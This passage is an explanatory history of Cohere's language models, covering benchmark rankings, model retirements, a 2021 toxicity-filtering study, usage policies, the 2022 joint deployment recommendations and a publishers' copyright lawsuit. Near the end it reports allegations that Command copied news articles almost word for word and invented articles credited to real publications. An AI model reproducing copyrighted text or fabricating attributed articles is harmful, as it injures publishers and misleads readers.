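By March 2023 Stanford had added Cohere's 52-billion-parameter Command model to its leaderboard. Radical Ventures, a Cohere investor, reported that Command tied for first place with text-davinci-002 and led on fairness. Cohere's xlarge model had come fifth with the same number of parameters, so most of the gain probably came from tuning, though Cohere had also updated the underlying model in November. Ed Grefenstette, Cohere's head of machine learning, called the result a "nice marketing moment" and told Analytics India Magazine that people should take leaderboards "with a grain of salt".

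Grefenstette's caution was justified. Perlitz and colleagues found that the top two models swapped places depending on whether Cohere's medium model was in the comparison. This is a general weakness of win rates. If model B beats model A on three tests out of five, B leads by 60% to 40% when only those two are ranked. If model C is added and always finishes directly behind A, then A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons (five against C and two against B), while B wins 6 (three against each). A now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. A company that enters several sizes of the same model can get this advantage without intending to.

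### Fewer sizes, new names and a test nobody can repeat

On 2 December 2022 Cohere cut its generation models to two sizes, medium for speed and xlarge for quality. It redirected requests for small to the new medium model and requests for large to the new xlarge, according to Cohere's *Model Sizing Update + Improvements*. It also dropped the medium embedding model and recommended the small one instead. Different embedding models arrange their numbers differently, so a customer who switches has to compute new embeddings for every stored document before searching again.

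About two weeks after HELM appeared, Cohere began redirecting requests for the June version of xlarge, which Stanford had tested, to the November version. A researcher who requested xlarge-20220609 to check the results would still have received answers, but from the newer model. Cohere considered that model better at most tasks, so the scores would probably have been higher, and the researcher could easily have blamed the prompts or suspected a mistake at Stanford.

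Stanford published its prompts and the models' outputs, so anyone can still check the grading, but nobody outside Cohere can run new prompts on the June model. Cohere did date its versions and announce the switch, and Liang and colleagues noted that providers were inconsistent about this. HELM's later website lists the June and November versions as separate models.

Cohere then renamed its models. Command-xlarge became "command", xlarge became "base", and medium became "base-light". The old names continued to work, as Cohere promised at the time. The new names reflected that Command was now the main product and base was the plain version for customers who still wanted to write their own few-shot prompts. The large and small embedding models became embed-english-v2.0 and embed-english-light-v2.0.

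### Retirement

Cohere's *Deprecations* says the company deprecated the Generate and Classify endpoints on 15 September 2025, but its *Migrating from the Generate API to the Chat API* gives 26 August for Generate. Cohere uses "deprecated" to mean closed to new customers but still open to recent users until a later shutdown. In the migration guide, however, it promises not to delete or disable Generate.

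Cohere retired fine-tuning more abruptly, on the same September date, and customers lost access to the models they had already trained. This also ended Classify, which had worked only with fine-tuned models since losing its default embedding models in January 2025.

Cohere directed Generate customers to its Chat endpoint, which treats the input as a message in a conversation. Chat has no setting for multiple outputs per request or for stop sequences, the strings at which a model should stop writing. Few-shot prompts often depend on stop sequences because models often generate another example after finishing the answer, so customers now had to trim the extra text themselves.

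The embedding models lasted longest. On 4 April 2026, Cohere withdrew embed-english-v2.0, its light version and the multilingual model of December 2022. Requests for them now fail, according to Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B*. Anyone who still had an archive indexed with one of them had to re-embed it with a newer model.

In late 2026 Cohere is still independent and sells language models to businesses, though it is much larger. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* put its annual recurring revenue at $240 million in April and named Royal Bank of Canada and Fujitsu among its customers. Its current models include Command A+ and North Mini Code. On 16 September it signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, a German company that helps businesses and governments use AI. The combined company would keep the Cohere name and have headquarters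 in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reported that the merger needed regulatory approval, and by early December there was no news that it had closed.

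## Reducing harm and the joint statement of June 2022

Cohere trained its models on text scraped from the open web. Some of that text is racist, abusive or false, and a model trained on it can produce similar text. At the launch, VentureBeat reported that Cohere had trained its generation models on 200 gigabytes of text left after some filtering, and its representation models on 3 terabytes of unfiltered text. The sources included Stack Exchange, Tumblr, the BBC and the New York Times.

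Representation models can learn prejudices from the web, though it makes some sense to filter only the text for the generation models, since representation models don't write anything. If a representation model gives women's résumés embeddings that are slightly less similar to "engineer", a search tool built on it will rank those résumés lower, and there will be no offensive sentence to alert anyone.

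### An experiment in filtering

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which deletes every document that contains a listed word. In August 2021, three months before the launch, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues proposed a subtler method in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). They all worked at Cohere, and two of them, Zhang and Frosst, were among its founders. They pointed out that a blocklist misses hateful pages that avoid the listed words and deletes harmless pages that quote a slur to discuss it. It also removes a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities.

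Their filter uses a language model to judge a passage as a whole. They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered text. Then they wrote four "trigger phrases" typical of the views they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." They added each phrase to the opening of every document and had the model compute how likely the phrase was as a continuation. For a document *d* and a phrase *t* made up of *n* tokens:

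log p(*t* | *d*) = log p(*t*₁ | *d*) + log p(*t*₂ | *d*, *t*₁) + … + log p(*t*ₙ | *d*, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

These logarithms are negative, and a score closer to zero means the phrase is more likely. The example phrase is more likely after a white supremacist tract than after a recipe. Ngo and colleagues removed a document if its highest score exceeded −4.0, so a document with scores of −5.1, −4.6, −3.8 and −6.0 would be removed because of the −3.8.

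The threshold of −4.0 probably applies to the average per token, which would mean that the model gave a typical token of the phrase a probability of about 2%. If it applied to the sum, the document would have a 2% chance of continuing with exactly that phrase, which is implausibly high for almost any page.

The filter removed 3.7% of the data. To check its accuracy, eleven Cohere employees read samples of the text. They found 9.43% of the documents proposed for removal harmful, compared with 0.66% of those proposed for keeping. But 83% of the documents proposed for removal were harmless, and another 5.86% discussed hateful views or argued against them.

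The filter also missed a lot of harmful text. The share it missed depends on whether the group proposed for removal was the 3.7% that the filter removed or the 10% with the highest scores, which the paper leaves unclear. If it was the top 10%, the filter would flag 100 of every 1,000 documents, about 9 of them harmful, and keep 900, about 6 of them harmful, so it would catch around 60% of the harmful documents. If it was the 3.7%, it would catch only about 35%. One reason for the misses is that the model processed at most 384 tokens, so hateful text far down a long page did not affect the score.

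Some of the filter's mistakes were political. When used with the phrase "Antifa is anti-American", it removed a newspaper's rules asking commenters to be civil, a complaint about religious morality and the introduction to a website for constitutional conservatives. Anyone who uses such a filter partly chooses which political views a model learns from. Ngo and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious user could use the method to remove opposition speech.

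They then trained models with 355 million parameters on different versions of the text:

| Training text | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity on lm1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 67.99% | 41.26 |
| Blocklist only | 0.88 | 62.19% | 46.68 |
| Blocklist and new filter | 0.78 | 67.54% | 43.49 |

Maximum toxicity measures how toxic a model's worst outputs are, as scored from 0 to 1 by Google's Perspective API, a tool for detecting abusive comments. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here the standard test set lm1b, so lower is better.

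The combined filters made the worst outputs less toxic and lowered the benchmark results only slightly. Surprisingly, the blocklist alone lowered those results more than the blocklist followed by a second filter. Ngo and colleagues took this as a sign that the text remaining after the second filter was better. However, they gave only one result for each version of the text, so some of the difference may be chance.

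They also suggested that filtered models score worse partly because the tests contain offensive text. About 2.3% of the lm1b examples include a word from the blocklist. But their follow-up comparison of two smaller models doesn't support this explanation. The model trained on blocklist-filtered text had 10% higher perplexity than the one trained on unfiltered text, and the gap was still 10% after they removed those examples from the test.

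There is no good evidence that Cohere used the new filter on its commercial models. At the launch, Gomez told VentureBeat that filtering took place "at the keyword and domain levels", which suggests lists of words and websites. That is close to the method his colleagues had criticized three months earlier.

### The weaknesses Cohere published

Cohere published unfavorable test results for its models. On BOLD, a set of prompts about people, occupations and ideologies, 5.4 of every 1,000 outputs were toxic, and the model mentioned men about twice as often as women. On RealToxicityPrompts, which uses the beginnings of sentences from the web, 8% of outputs were toxic, rising to 38% on "challenging" prompts, which tend to provoke toxic text from language models. A shop that generates product descriptions would rarely see such outputs, but some users of a public chatbot will try to provoke them.

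It isn't entirely clear which model these figures describe. According to the introduction to the safety results, they are for the large model, but the RealToxicityPrompts results are labeled "XLarge" in the table. The BOLD figures can't be from xlarge, because VentureBeat reported them at the launch, months before that model came out.

The same table lists a maximum toxicity of 0.93, which matches the unfiltered model's score in the 2021 experiment. The models and prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that keyword and domain filtering had made the commercial model's worst outputs less toxic.

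Cohere told customers to add their own safeguards and not to use the models for decisions about individuals, such as ranking job applicants. Cohere reported a score of 51.95 on StereoSet, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, where 50 means no preference. That is a good score, but the warning was still sensible, since VentureBeat reported that one of the models, Otter, tended to associate men with jobs such as scientist and women with jobs such as housekeeper.

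### Usage rules and the Moderate endpoint

Cohere's *Usage Guidelines*, an early version of its rules, required every developer to describe the intended use and get Cohere's approval. Cohere loosened this in early 2022 by letting customers fine-tune models without waiting for what it called "Full Access approval". The guidelines banned fraud, spam, political manipulation, automated posting on social media and applications that classify people by race or other protected characteristics. Customers had to report apparent violations within 24 hours. They could attack the models to find weaknesses, as long as they reported any harmful output immediately.

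Some of Cohere's rules were hard to follow. One prohibited perpetuating racism or sexism "even if unintentional", but Cohere warned in its own documentation that its models might stereotype people, so a customer could break the rule by using the product as intended. In practice, the rule mostly gave Cohere grounds to cut off almost any customer it wanted to.

In 2022 Cohere also released a tool for checking text, described in *Introducing Moderate Tool (Beta)!*. Customers sent text to the Moderate endpoint and received a confidence score for each of nine categories: profanity, hate speech, violence, self-harm, sexual content, non-consensual sexual content, harassment, spam and hazardous information such as personal data. A chatbot could then withhold any reply with a high score for hate speech. Customers had to set the threshold themselves, and Cohere gave no error rates to guide them. It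 said only that performance should improve significantly over the coming weeks.

OpenAI had a similar tool. On 10 August 2022 it announced a faster and more accurate version, free for its API customers (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022).

### The seven recommendations

On 2 June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published their "Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment". The full text, in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), has seven recommendations under three headings.

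Under its first heading, "Prohibit misuse", the joint statement recommends that providers publish usage rules forbidding material harm, for example through spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots opinion), and build systems to enforce them, such as rate limits or approval of applications before they go live. Cohere already had rules and an approval process, and its trial keys came with rate limits from October. At launch, it said it planned to monitor risks with tools for detecting harmful output, but there is little public evidence of how much monitoring it did or how many customers it cut off.

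Under "Mitigate unintentional harm", the three companies recommended reducing harmful behavior in advance, for instance by evaluating models thoroughly and learning from human feedback. They also recommended documenting known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code. Cohere did well on documentation, as its toxicity figures show. Its record on prevention is less clear. It filtered the text for its generation models and retrained the smaller ones on a new dataset in 2022, but it didn't show that the new versions were less toxic than the old ones.

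The third heading, "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", covers three recommendations. One is to build diverse teams and seek a wide range of views, so that models don't fail for some groups of people. Cohere had an external advisory council by the time it launched, though VentureBeat's report doesn't name the members or describe any advice they gave.

The joint statement also recommends disclosing lessons about safety and misuse. OpenAI had done this in March, when it reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, and that promotions for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies had been more of a problem than it expected. It had also limited the length of outputs to prevent propaganda, but found that the limits had little effect on violations. Cohere shared its research on filtering, but it doesn't appear to have published a comparable account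 of what its customers did with its models.

The last recommendation is to treat the people who review and label text with respect, for example by letting them opt out of a task. Someone has to read hateful text to teach a filter to recognize it. In Cohere's 2021 experiment, its own employees did this. Cohere doesn't seem to have published any standards for outside labelers in 2022. OpenAI had called the mental health of such workers "an industry-wide challenge" in March. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that an OpenAI contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text. That work began before the joint statement came out.

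### Support and objections

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, gave supportive comments. Anthropic called the practices "an important step" and said language models had significant safety problems. Google called the initiative thoughtful. None of the four promised to follow the recommendations.

Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and led the work on HELM, also praised the three companies for taking a first step. But he wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help write detailed norms, and said the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result.

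Two weeks before the joint statement, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that a board review researchers' requests for access to a model. At least three reviewers, including one from the company that built the model, would make a recommendation on each request. The company would still make the final decision, but everyone could see when it went against the board. They thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board with no developers might achieve little.

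Their proposal covered access for research and explicitly left out products, so it wasn't a direct alternative to the joint statement. But the concern about legitimacy applies to both. The three companies that wrote the recommendations all sold access to language models, and some of their advice suited that business. Rate limits and monitoring are practical for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but a group that publishes a model for anyone to download can't impose them. The companies still hoped their principles would be useful for open models too.

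The recommendations were also voluntary. VentureBeat's *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs* called them "rather abstract", noted that nobody could enforce them, and suggested that the companies might be preparing early for the European Union's AI Act. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies deepfakes, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work". He was talking about a later agreement on AI-generated media, but it had the same weakness, because companies that hadn't signed could carry on as before.

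A more serious problem is that the recommendations include no way to measure compliance. They include "comprehensive model evaluation" but don't specify a test, a passing score or an outside auditor, so Cohere's 38% toxicity rate on challenging prompts can't be judged a pass or a failure. If a provider claimed to follow all seven recommendations, its customers would have no way to check.

The statement also doesn't mention copyright or whether a company needs permission to use training text, which it discusses only as a source of bias. This was a large omission for companies whose models depended on other people's writing.

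The joint statement offered a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. It called the practices preliminary and a "first step", said they would probably change significantly, and promised updates made with the wider community. In June 2022 there was little commercial experience on which to base detailed rules, and a fixed toxicity limit might have become outdated. The strength of this defense depends on the steps that followed.

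### After the statement

The three companies don't appear to have revised the statement. OpenAI's page still had the June 2022 text in 2026, and AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models* had the same wording in 2025.

Meanwhile, the companies moved away from requiring approval for applications, one of the safeguards they had listed. OpenAI dropped this requirement on 25 October 2022 and stopped requiring developers to register applications two weeks later, according to an unofficial copy of its *Usage policies*. It said it would instead use a combination of automated and manual monitoring. By August 2024, AI21 Labs' *Responsible use* also allowed customers to serve live users without further approval if they followed the company's rules. This was consistent with the statement, which had offered approval only as one option. Reviewing every application by hand would also have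 become very expensive as the number of customers grew.

Cohere made more specific promises to governments. In September 2023 it signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies would publish reports on major new models, covering safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and the results of adversarial testing. This promise is easier to check than a general call to document weaknesses, because outsiders can see whether a company has published a report. Cohere also signed Canada's voluntary code of conduct for AI. In a statement to a US Senate forum, Gomez said that Cohere was the only developer of large language models to have signed both.

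Cohere's *Usage Policy*, last updated on 21 November 2024, no longer includes an approval step. It bans automated decisions about individuals in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare, and requires public chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It no longer bans unintentional racism, but now prohibits promoting or glorifying racism. The early guidelines allowed customers to test the models by attacking them if they reported the results, while the current policy requires Cohere's authorization or compliance with a separate disclosure policy.

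### The publishers' lawsuit

In February 2025 fourteen news and magazine publishers, including Condé Nast, The Guardian and the Toronto Star, sued Cohere in New York for copyright and trademark infringement. The complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *AI's Risky Business*, alleges that Cohere copied their work to train its Command models. Those models came after the ones Cohere launched in 2021, and the plaintiffs do not include the BBC or the New York Times, which Gomez had named as sources of training text. But the complaint concerns the same basic practice of collecting text from news sites.

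The case is also about what the models produce. *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the publishers submitted 75 examples and said 50 of them included word-for-word copies. In one example, a user asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter" and Command allegedly reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes. Command can look up web pages when it answers a question, so it may copy an article that wasn't in its training text, and filtering that text wouldn't prevent this.

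The publishers also allege that Command invents articles and attributes them to real publications. Cohere's usage policy prohibits customers from intentionally generating text that may infringe copyright, but it does little to stop the model from copying an article in reply to an ordinary question.

On 13 November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon denied Cohere's motion to dismiss parts of the case. She found that the publishers had offered enough examples for a jury to consider, and left Cohere's argument that it had copied very little for a later stage. The copyright part of the motion concerned outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere’s AI Training Advances* (2025), so the ruling didn't settle whether Cohere was allowed to train on the articles.

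Cohere has since filed its answer to the complaint. Law360 reported in *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* that a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on AI use in their own newsrooms. The case was still open at the end of August 2026, according to a list of AI lawsuits in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). Motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide claims without a trial, are due on 18 December 2026.
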